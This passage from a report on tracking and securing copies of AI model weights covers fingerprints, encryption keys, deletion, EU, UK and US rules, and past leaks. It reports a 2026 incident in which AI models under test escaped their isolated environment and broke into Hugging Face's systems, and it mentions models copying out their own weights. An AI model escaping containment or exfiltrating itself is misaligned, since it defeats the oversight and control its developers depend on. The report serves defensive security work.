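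Fingerprints do worse against determined attackers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for the particular weaknesses of ten recent methods. The attacks bypassed all ten completely and left the models highly useful. The study came out a year before *The Shape of Ownership* and did not cover its method. Still, it is much easier for a fingerprint to survive ordinary fine-tuning than a thief who knows how it works, and a state that steals a frontier model has the resources to look for the fingerprint.

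### Tracing the source of a leak

A fingerprint shared by every copy can show whose model leaked but not which copy. To trace the source, the developer has to mark each recipient's copy differently, as *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) explains. Most research on tracing comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a model together and each receives a copy, so the results may not carry over to a commercial serving fleet. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving modification as separate abilities, and a mark may have one without the others.

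Eleven bits are enough to give each of the imaginary developer's 1,354 copies its own number, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. A practical mark needs more bits because thieves can combine copies. Someone with two marked copies can find where they differ and average the weights to weaken both marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) finds that standard methods of embedding marks are inherently vulnerable to this attack and presents marks trained specifically to resist it.

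Individual marks also interfere with hashing, because they give every copy different weights and therefore a different hash, so the developer can no longer check all the copies against one value. A server that clones a marked copy also clones its mark, so the mark can't distinguish the clone from the original. A developer could more easily mark copies by recipient, with one mark for each cloud company and another for the outside tester.

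If a leaked model then contained the tester's mark, the developer would know to start its investigation with the tester's copy, but not who took it. It could have been one of the tester's employees, a hacker who broke into the tester's systems, or someone at the developer who duplicated the file before it was sent. Marks also help only after the model appears somewhere the developer can examine it.

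### Claims and evidence

Hashes, signatures and logs cannot prove that no other copy exists, because a stolen file on an unplugged drive cannot be queried and generates no log entries. Even conclusive proof that someone deleted a known copy would not rule out others.

| Claim | Hash | Signature | Attestation | Log | Fingerprint or mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This file is unaltered | Yes, if the reference hash is genuine | Yes, since signing, if the key is safe | Yes, for data read through an attested hash check | No | No, because it is meant to survive changes |
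| This machine holds these weights | Only if the machine is honest | No | Yes, if it checks the weights as they load and nobody has extracted the hardware's keys | Only that a system recorded loading them | Suggests that it runs this model or a derived version |
| This access happened | No | No | No | Yes, if the system that wrote the entry was honest | Can show that a copy leaked, but not when or by whom |
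| No other copy exists | No | No | No | No | No |

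## What is gained by keeping fewer copies and encrypting them?

No log or hash can prove that nobody holds a copy the developer doesn't know about, but keeping the weights in fewer places and encrypting them makes such a copy harder to obtain. Both measures also make the register easier to check.

### Why extra copies are a risk

In a 2024 study, RAND recommended centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. This measure is part of the second of the study's five security levels, which should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. RAND called centralisation a prerequisite for many other protections, since a developer can't guard or monitor a copy it has forgotten.

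A thief needs only the worst-protected copy. RAND illustrates this with cases from outside AI. Somebody stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment. A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and camera locations. Better protection of the main system would not have helped in any of these cases.

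The equivalent at an AI developer might be an old training checkpoint or a "temporary" copy that a researcher never deleted. RAND's third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, therefore prevents researchers from making copies on their own. The weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, and at most 20 people can make another full copy. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve the copying each time and set the number of copies in advance.

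### Access through an interface

Most people who work with a model need its outputs, not the file itself. At RAND's third security level, even authorised users can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three alternatives to direct access.

Staff can use a narrow interface that the security team has reviewed. Testers send and receive text, and researchers who fine-tune the model can send in data and training corrections without seeing the weights. Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time would let a user copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

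For more flexible work, researchers can run their own code on a server that limits how much data they can take out. RAND's example allows each researcher 1 GB a month and caps the number of accounts at 50. One researcher would need about 42 years to remove the 0.5 TB version of the imaginary developer's model, but 50 working together would need only ten months, so the cap on accounts matters as much as the monthly allowance.

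The third option is an isolated computer or network in a secure room. Engineers can do anything with the weights there, but they can't bring storage devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to scale.

### Recounting the 1,354 copies

Suppose the imaginary developer adopts a stricter policy after it finishes training its model. The serving instances stop keeping a copy on their local disks, and most evaluation teams, including the outside tester, switch to using the model through an interface.

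| Group | Copies before | New rule | Copies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained checkpoints | 120 | Keep 8 of the 40, each in 2 places instead of 3 | 16 |
| Derived versions | 24 | No change | 24 |
| Disk caches of serving instances | 600 | Load from the region's store or from a running instance | 0 |
| Copies in accelerator memory | 600 | No change | 600 |
| Evaluation copies | 10 | Keep 2 in a secure room for research on the model's internal workings | 2 |
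| Total | 1,354 | | 642 |

The total number of copies falls by about half, and the number of distinct versions falls from 46 to 14. Copies on disk fall much further, from 754 to 42. The 600 copies in accelerator memory remain because the developer needs them to serve its customers.

If each copy on disk had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one would fall from 7.3% (1 − 0.9999^754) to 0.4% (1 − 0.9999^42). The actual gain is probably smaller, because the copies are neither independent nor equally exposed. An intruder who controls the serving software can read the weights from memory even if there is no copy on disk. Removing one forgotten copy from a researcher's workstation could reduce the risk more than removing several hundred caches.

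### One facility for each weight enclave

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, named after RAND's fifth and highest security level, is stricter about location and requires each weight enclave to be inside a single physical facility. The wider secure network around the enclaves may connect offices and data centres in different cities, but it does not give direct access to the weights.

The rule keeps the weights off long-distance links, which a state might be able to tap. The standard leaves open whether anyone can secure such links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The rule doesn't limit the number of copies, because a developer may have several enclaves, and each can hold as many serving instances as fit in the building.

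The rule also helps with accounting because the enclave's boundary lies within one building, with one set of entrances. Nobody may be alone in the protected area, and two people must authorise any sensitive operation on the weights. The document is an early draft (version 0.1), so these details may change.

### How encrypted weights reach an accelerator

RAND recommends encrypting stored weights with a key of at least 256 bits, or 32 bytes. In a well-designed system, the weights then go through six steps:

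1. The software that saves the weights encrypts the file with a random key.
2. The developer keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and controls their use.
3. A server that needs the model starts a protected environment, and its hardware produces a signed report of the software running there (the attestation described earlier).
4. The key service checks the report against a list of approved software. If it matches, the service sends the key in a form that only that environment can read.
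5. The accelerator decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory and begins to answer requests.
6. When the instance shuts down, it clears its memory, and only the encrypted file remains.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to carry out the fifth step on an accelerator with its own protected environment. In one, only the accelerator can use the key, and the rest of the server passes along data it can't read. In the other, the server's main processor decrypts the weights in its own protected environment and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so the weights are readable in two places.

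The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows decryption only inside the accelerator. It also requires the chip to block the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting and to keep its keys in a separate component that the server can't reach.

The accelerator has to decrypt the weights because it needs the actual numbers to do its calculations. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it too immature for models of this size. Every running instance therefore has readable weights in its memory.

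For its fifth level, RAND proposed a special device that would store the weights as well as the keys. The device could run and fine-tune the model but never output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing version.

### Counting keys and key releases

With encryption, a thief needs both a file and its key. The developer still has to track the encrypted files, but the keys become the most important thing to account for.

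A key is much easier to move than a model. Under a limit of 42 kilobits per second, the 0.5 TB version would take three years to send, but a 32-byte key would take about six milliseconds. Side-channel attacks, which infer data from a machine's electricity use, sounds or radio emissions, pose a similar problem. RAND notes that many experts think these attacks are too slow to steal a whole model, but that they could reveal a key. The developer therefore shouldn't relax its limits on outbound data just because the files are encrypted.

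The advantage of keys is that the developer can hold them in a few devices that record every release. It can then balance the releases against the copies in use:

closing loaded copies = opening loaded copies + key releases − shutdowns

Suppose 600 instances are running at midnight. Over the next day, the key service releases 230 keys and 210 instances shut down, so 620 should be running the following midnight. If only 619 report in, one key release has no matching instance. The instance may have failed during start-up, or somebody may have obtained the key for another purpose. The developer can look up which machine requested the key and what software that machine reported.

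Unlike the simple copy count, this balance can reveal a theft over the network. If a thief has to request a key to use a stolen file, the request creates a record.

The method has gaps. If a key leaks from an approved machine, the thief can decrypt any number of files without requesting it again. An instance that clones readable weights from its neighbour also needs no key, so the developer should make every clone request its own key release. The method also doesn't cover unencrypted copies made before it was in place, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the protection. For dangerous models, they suggest keeping the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even the developer's staff can't read them directly.

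The developer also has to decide how many files each key decrypts. Its 42 stored copies would need 14 keys if it used one per version, or 42 if it used one per copy. With a separate key for each copy, the release of a key would show which file somebody meant to open. Separate keys hardly reduce the damage from a theft, since a thief needs only one copy, but they let the developer destroy one copy's key without affecting the rest.

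### What stays exposed while the model runs

The accelerator's own protection matters most while the weights are in use, and it varies between manufacturers. In early 2026, elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* compared the main types of accelerator using public documentation. Only NVIDIA's appeared to have a protected environment on the chip.

| Accelerator | Protection in early 2026 |
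|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Protected environment on the chip, but not for large-scale training |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Protected environment on the chip; also encrypts traffic between chips that share a model |
| AMD Instinct | Relies on a protected environment in the server's main processor |
| Google TPU | Security features such as verified start-up, but no protected environment on the chip |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Amazon's system can verify the software before decrypting the weights, but the chips have no protected environment |

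NVIDIA's chips have weaknesses too. The H100 blocks access to its memory but doesn't encrypt the contents, and the timing of memory transfers could leak information. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Blackwell still depends on the main processor to isolate memory and check code.

RAND made protection against physical attacks one of its conditions for using this technology at its fourth level. The chips on sale in early 2026 did not meet that condition, because their makers exclude such attacks from the threats they promise to stop.

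Approved software can also leak weights. An intruder who controls the server can run a series of permitted operations that are harmless individually but together copy data out, which the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls a composition attack. The chip could reject any sequence that the developer hasn't approved, or the developer could allow only larger blocks of code that it has checked whole. The standard found no such defence in current commercial accelerators.

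### Deleting a copy

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the data stays until something overwrites it. Overwriting 2 TB at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes. Old data may still survive on solid-state drives, which keep spare storage cells that ordinary software can't reach. Staff can't overwrite a drive that has failed, so they have to destroy it. RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

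Destroying the encryption key is faster than deleting each copy of the weights. It also makes every file encrypted with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups and files a thief has already taken. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or saved the decrypted weights.

Deleting weights by destroying their encryption key conflicts with the usual practice of backing up keys. If the developer keeps three backups of a key, it has to find and destroy all of them. RAND's fifth security level allows no way to recover a lost key, which makes deletion more certain but means that a mistake could destroy the model.

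Neither wiping a drive nor destroying a key shows whether someone made a copy earlier. Suppose the developer wipes server 212 on 30 November while an auditor watches. The auditor can confirm that the drive is blank, but it would be just as blank if someone had copied the weights to another machine on 10 November. Similarly, destroying a key doesn't show whether it leaked from an approved machine the week before.

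Evidence about earlier copying has to come from records made at the time, such as logs of key releases, storage and outbound traffic. The developer should keep those records longer than the copies they describe. Deletion is still worthwhile because nobody can steal the copy afterwards. A checkpoint that the developer deletes after a week is exposed for about 2% as long as one it keeps for a year.

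### What fewer copies cost

Keeping fewer copies makes it harder to recover from failures. Suppose each storage site has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its copy, and replacing the model would cost $200 million:

| Storage sites | Chance of losing every copy in a year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $2 million |
| 2 | 0.01% | $20,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | $200 |

A second site is worth having, while a third saves less than $20,000 a year. But the sites aren't fully independent, because one mistaken command or lost key could make both copies unusable.

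Retention limits need to be looser during training. The K2-Horizon team once went back about 2,500 steps, or ten saved checkpoints, after its model's error rose. If the team had kept only the latest eight checkpoints, it would have already deleted the one it needed.

Serving instances don't need disk caches if the machines in a region have fast connections. After a power cut, one instance could read 2 TB from the region's store in 200 seconds at 10 GB per second. Yao and He's measurements imply that a running instance could then clone the weights to another in about five seconds. The number of running instances would double with each round of cloning, so all 150 in the region would have the weights after eight rounds, or about 40 more seconds. On slower networks, removing the caches could delay recovery much more.

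Researchers would probably notice the restrictions most. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools, including popular ones for debugging and for studying a model's internal workings, require full access to the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so researchers there would have to get each program tested and signed before running it. Someone who now sees the result of a code change within a minute might have to wait much longer.

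The rules also make it harder to use several cloud companies and types of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. As elsiejang1 points out, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. A developer could keep its most sensitive model on NVIDIA's protected chips, but it would have fewer machines available for it. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could provide the isolation its fourth level requires.

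Training one model across several sites would have to change if large transfers between enclaves were made on physical drives. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* speculates that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange their updates this way once a day.

### The case against heavy restriction

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on its first two security levels but not on the highest ones. Some thought further restrictions were unnecessary because the third level was enough against any attacker. Others thought they were futile because no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND answered that better interfaces would let more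 people work without direct access.

A company that adopts strict rules when its competitors don't may also fall behind them. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, argues that this gives each company a reason to invest too little in security. Nevo proposes that the US government help build highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, beginning with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch.

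Even perfect control of the weights wouldn't protect a developer's other secrets, such as its research methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a developer can't isolate these methods in one digital object as it can its weights. The methods are in source code, documents, messages and people's memories. Protecting them against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. If a competitor can learn the methods and train a similar model, strict control of weight copies protects less of the developer's lead, though it still keeps the finished model from thieves who couldn't train one themselves.

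These objections are much weaker against deleting old checkpoints, keeping weights off staff machines and encrypting stored files, which all cost little compared with the price of a model. Isolated facilities and strict limits on research tools are harder to justify unless the developer expects a capable state to target it.

One compromise is to prepare the strictest measures now and adopt them only when they are needed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes this as the aim of the group behind the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which wants US developers to be able to reach the fifth level within three to six months of deciding to do so. But stricter measures can't recover a copy that somebody has already taken, so a developer would have to decide several months before training the model it wants to protect.

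## What are developers required to do, and what happens when a copy is unaccounted for?

The most specific public rules on copies of model weights are in the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, in the chapter titled *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A developer that signs it agrees to keep a register of where it stores unreleased weights and to report a theft within five days. But the code doesn't specify how often developers must count the copies or how reliably they must detect a missing or extra one.

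### The EU code's rules on copies

Appendix 4.2 of the code pairs each security objective with a measure for reaching it. For copies, the objective is accountability over all stored model parameters "across all devices and locations", and the measure is a secure internal registry of those devices and locations.

Under the rest of the appendix, the developer sets up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, which would include a thief's server. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and decrypts them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. An unencrypted disk cache on a serving machine or a crash file containing readable weights would break that rule. The developer also uses protected hardware "as appropriate" and has its data centres searched regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

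A registry could meet this wording and still record very little. The imaginary developer could list each storage system once, even if one holds 40 checkpoints, and leave out versions, hashes, custodians and the origin of each copy. The rule also refers to stored parameters, so the 600 copies in accelerator memory may not count. "Accountability over all copies" suggests something stronger than a list of machines, and a regulator could insist on that, but the code doesn't specify what such accountability would involve.

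Developers may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. They have to justify the change in their Model Report, a document they give the EU's AI Office about a model's risks and safeguards. They can also phase in the security measures as a model becomes more capable.

The security commitment ends when the developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But if open-weight models are only a few months behind, the commitment may cover a particular model for only that long. The exemption is hard to apply to a model that is generally less capable than the best open-weight model but better at one dangerous task.

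### The five-day deadline

Measure 9.3 requires a developer to send a first report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include theft of the weights and a model copying out its own weights. The developer must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model's involvement led to the breach.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. An analysis of the root cause can follow. If the imaginary developer realises on 1 March that somebody has copied V-40, its first report is due by 6 March. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks, which means by 3 April and 1 May if it uses all the time allowed. If it resolves the incident on 15 May, the final report is due by 14 July. It is unclear when a theft of weights would count as resolved,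 since the thief can keep the copy indefinitely.

Under the EU code, a developer has to report an unexplained mismatch in its register only if it suspects a breach. Poor records can therefore delay a report, because a developer with few logs has less evidence on which to base a suspicion. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has to notify the NRC of an alarm it can't resolve in time, whatever it believes about the cause.

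### Who has signed and what is binding

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter concerns only the most advanced models, so it doesn't apply to many of the signatories, which are small companies.

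The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of these models to protect them and their physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance, though it is not conclusive evidence, according to the code's opening text, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but can meet them by other methods, which need not include a register of copies.

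### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and require a provider to reduce a risk. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also have a model withdrawn from the market, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

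Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the aim was to find out how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

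The Office could use such a request to ask for a developer's register, but checking it would be much harder. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the Office's powers over general-purpose models don't include unannounced visits to data centres. The Office may learn more from employees, such as an engineer who knows about unlisted copies. It has opened a secure channel through which people who work with a provider can report violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

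A larger uncertainty is whether the Act covers models still in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

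By October the Commission had nonetheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about such incidents, after finding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The same exemption could matter for stolen weights, because a developer's most valuable model is often one it hasn't released yet. The code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, so a signatory has agreed to track and protect an unreleased model from the start. But if the exemption covers that model, the AI Office might be unable to fine the developer for losing it.

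### Rules in Britain and the United States

The British government published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Developers who follow it keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and how these depend on each other, and have tools to track, authenticate and secure them. When they share parts of a model, they publish hashes so that recipients can check those parts. They dispose of models securely when they transfer or retire them. The inventory covers data, software and models, so a company could follow the code without counting copies of weights separately. The code sets no deadline for reporting a stolen model.

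An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the US federal government who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If somebody stole V-40 and kept it without harming anyone, the imaginary developer would have to report the theft under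 the EU code but not in California.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, Illinois legislation covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and state rules of this kind rely partly on annual third-party audits. An auditor could compare a register of copies with the storage systems, but only if the terms of the audit include that check.

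### What developers disclose

The leading developers' public policies deal mostly with access to weights. Anthropic has described its approval system, limits on outbound data and controls on where employees can write weights. The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. RAND's second level includes centralising all copies of the weights, so Google has indirectly adopted that goal for some models. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists access management, monitoring and encryption.

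None of these documents gives the number of copies of any model or the result of checking a register against a physical count. Developers have good reason to keep a register secret, since a thief could use it to find copies. They could still publish how often they count, how many mismatches they find and how long it takes to explain them.

Outsiders check some of the companies' security. OpenAI's framework provides for regular third-party audits, and Anthropic's 2025 policy called for independent testers and for checks on a sample of its controls. Both companies also hold certificates under ISO 27001, an international security standard whose list of controls includes an inventory of information assets. An auditor can confirm that an inventory exists and that staff maintain it, but the certificate doesn't show whether anyone searched for unlisted copies of the weights.

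Under the EU code, developers include any reports from outside security reviewers in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. But the code provides for these reviews only when a developer's own expertise is inadequate. The public gets at most a summary of the Model Report, from which the developer can remove sensitive details.

### Comparison with the nuclear rules

The table compares the duties of a US plant that holds a formula quantity of nuclear material with those of a developer that has signed the EU code.

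| | Nuclear plant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Needs a licence, and the NRC must approve its accounting plan | Needs no licence; normally submits a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market |
| Records | Identity, measured content, location and custodian of each item | Devices and locations where it stores weights |
| Full count | At least every six months | No set interval |
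| Detection power | 99% for missing items that add up to five formula kilograms; 95% for a sudden loss of that amount in processing | None stated |
| Insiders | Must detect falsification by any one employee and by certain pairs | Background checks, training, and periodic tests of employees' integrity |
| Outside checks | NRC inspectors, who can arrive unannounced | Requests from the AI Office; outside security reviews in some cases |
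| First report of a theft | One hour after discovery | Five days after becoming aware of it |

The lack of a stated detection power is probably the most important difference. A plant operator who must detect a particular loss with 95% probability can calculate whether the plant's instruments are good enough, and an inspector can check the calculation. The term "accountability" sets no such figure, so neither the developer nor the AI Office can do the same. A comparable rule for weights might require a developer to detect 95% of unlisted copies on its own machines within a day, and to notice outbound data equal to a tenth of the size of the model's smallest useful version. Testers could then plant dummy files and send harmless data out to see whether the developer met the standard.

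Running a plutonium plant requires permission because the material is dangerous from the first day, whereas a developer doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has been trained. The difference in licensing matters less for the accounts, because a regulator could approve a developer's accounting plan without licensing the model.

The EU code calls for a register but not a regular count. In that respect it is weaker than the first US rules after the losses at NUMEC, which required a physical inventory at least once a year.

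### How known leaks came to light

In October 2022, NovelAI, which sells AI-written stories and AI-generated images, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. The announcement mentioned software and source code but not weights. Files from the company soon circulated online, including weights for its image generator. A register might have shown the company sooner which models were in the affected repositories, but it was unlikely to reveal the theft because the company still had its copies. Logs of who read the files and measurements of outbound data would have been more likely to reveal it.

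Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 GB at 16 bits each, which is small enough for a home computer's disk. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already shared them widely.

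A register would have listed the researchers who had the weights, but it would not have shown which of them leaked the files. Meta might have been able to identify the leaker if it had put a different mark in each recipient's copy.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a watermarked, low-precision version of an older model that Mistral had distributed to a few customers.

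A register would have given Mistral a better chance than Meta of tracing its leak, because Mistral had fewer recipients. Recording the precision and watermark of each customer's copy would have quickly narrowed the search. Giving the customer access only through an interface would have prevented the employee from uploading the file, which a register could not have done.

Meta had another leak in July 2024, when weights for its largest Llama 3.1 model appeared online about a day before their official release. The early copy did little harm because Meta was about to publish the model anyway. A list of partners who already had the files would have been the natural place to start an investigation.

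OpenAI had two notable security incidents in 2026, neither of which is known to have involved stolen weights. In May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of software packages from TanStack, an open-source project. Sharma reports in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that the attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices and that the attacker took a limited amount of credential material from some of the company's code repositories. Credentials, like encryption keys, are too small for traffic accounting to detect. A developer in this position has to replace them and check every use of the old ones, including any requests to read weights.

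The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which an AI agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A register of copies wouldn't have revealed the break-in, because the models didn't need to move their weights, but records of outbound connections from the test machines could have if somebody had been watching them.

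The LLaMA and miqu leaks both came from recipients of the weights, so copies sent to outsiders need at least as much attention as those on the developer's own servers.

### A procedure for five kinds of mismatch

A developer should decide how to handle mismatches before the first one occurs. As at a nuclear plant, the custodian of a copy shouldn't lead the investigation, and an explanation should count only if a separate record supports it. Investigators should first save the logs and the state of the machines, because an automatic restart or clean-up can destroy both within hours. The table outlines the process and includes an illustrative time limit for missing copies.

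| Mismatch | First step | Harmless causes to check | When to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted copy found | Disconnect the machine without erasing anything | Forgotten test copy, backup or snapshot | The machine could reach outside networks and its traffic records have gaps |
| Listed copy missing | Look for the drive or the deletion record | Crashed instance, late entry, drive sent for repair | Nobody finds the copy or proof of its destruction within a day |
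| Altered hash | Take the copy out of service and keep it | Failing disk, rearranged file | Some layers have changed, or somebody has changed the reference hash |
| Unexplained key release | Block further releases of that key | Instance that failed while starting | Nobody can show what the requesting machine did with the key |
| Unexplained outbound data | Slow or cut the connection | Legitimate transfer that nobody registered, new type of log | The total since the problem began could hold a useful part of the model |

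Investigators examine an unlisted copy before anyone deletes it, because the file's history may be the best evidence of who made it. They identify the version, establish how long the copy was there and work out how much data could have left. Suppose a 2 TB copy was on a workstation for 12 days and the workstation could send 100 megabits per second. Sending the whole copy would take 1.9 days, so there was time to send it six times. If reliable traffic records show that the workstation sent only 3 GB, nobody copied the whole model over the network, although somebody could still have copied it to a drive. Once the investigators have finished, the developer either registers the copy or erases it along with any backups.

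If a copy disappears from an accelerator's memory, the developer can usually explain it from the server's restart record. A missing drive is more serious. If the drive was encrypted, the developer checks whether anyone has requested its key since the drive was last seen, and then destroys the key. If it was unencrypted, the developer has to assume that someone can run the model.

An altered hash points to a change in the copy more than to theft. The hashes of the 1 GB shards help to find the cause. If one of 2,000 shards has changed, the disk may be failing. If all of them have changed, software may have rearranged the file, and restoring the original order will show whether the weights are the same. Changes confined to a few layers suggest that somebody fine-tuned or sabotaged the model. The developer can replace the copy with a verified one, but must also check every copy that servers made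 from the altered one.

After an unexplained key release, investigators look for traces of a failed start-up on the machine that requested the key. If they find none, the developer has to treat every file the key can decrypt as exposed. It can re-encrypt its own files with a new key, but a thief who already has one of the old files can still open it with the old key.

Developers have the least time to respond when the discrepancy is in outbound data. At 1 gigabit per second, the 0.5 TB version can be transferred out in about an hour, so the developer should slow or cut the connection before it knows the cause, even though some of these interruptions will turn out to be unnecessary. Investigators should also add up past discrepancies to find a slow theft, because 20 GB of unexplained data a day comes to 0.5 TB in 25 days.

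If the investigators can't explain a mismatch within the time limit, senior managers should treat the weights as stolen when they decide what to protect next. They also have to consider whether they already have the reasonable suspicion that requires a report under the EU code, because an internal investigation doesn't extend the five-day deadline.

Missing nuclear material can sometimes be recovered. THORP's operator pumped the leaked liquid out of the concrete cell, and the Russian police caught Leonid Smirnov with the uranium. But if the police seize a drive containing stolen weights, the developer still can't tell whether the thief made another copy first. The developer can ask websites to take down public copies, check suspicious services for the model's fingerprint, and warn the authorities about what the stolen version can do without its safeguards. The register should keep a permanent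 entry for the leaked version, with the number and location of outside copies marked as unknown, so that nobody later assumes those weights are still private.
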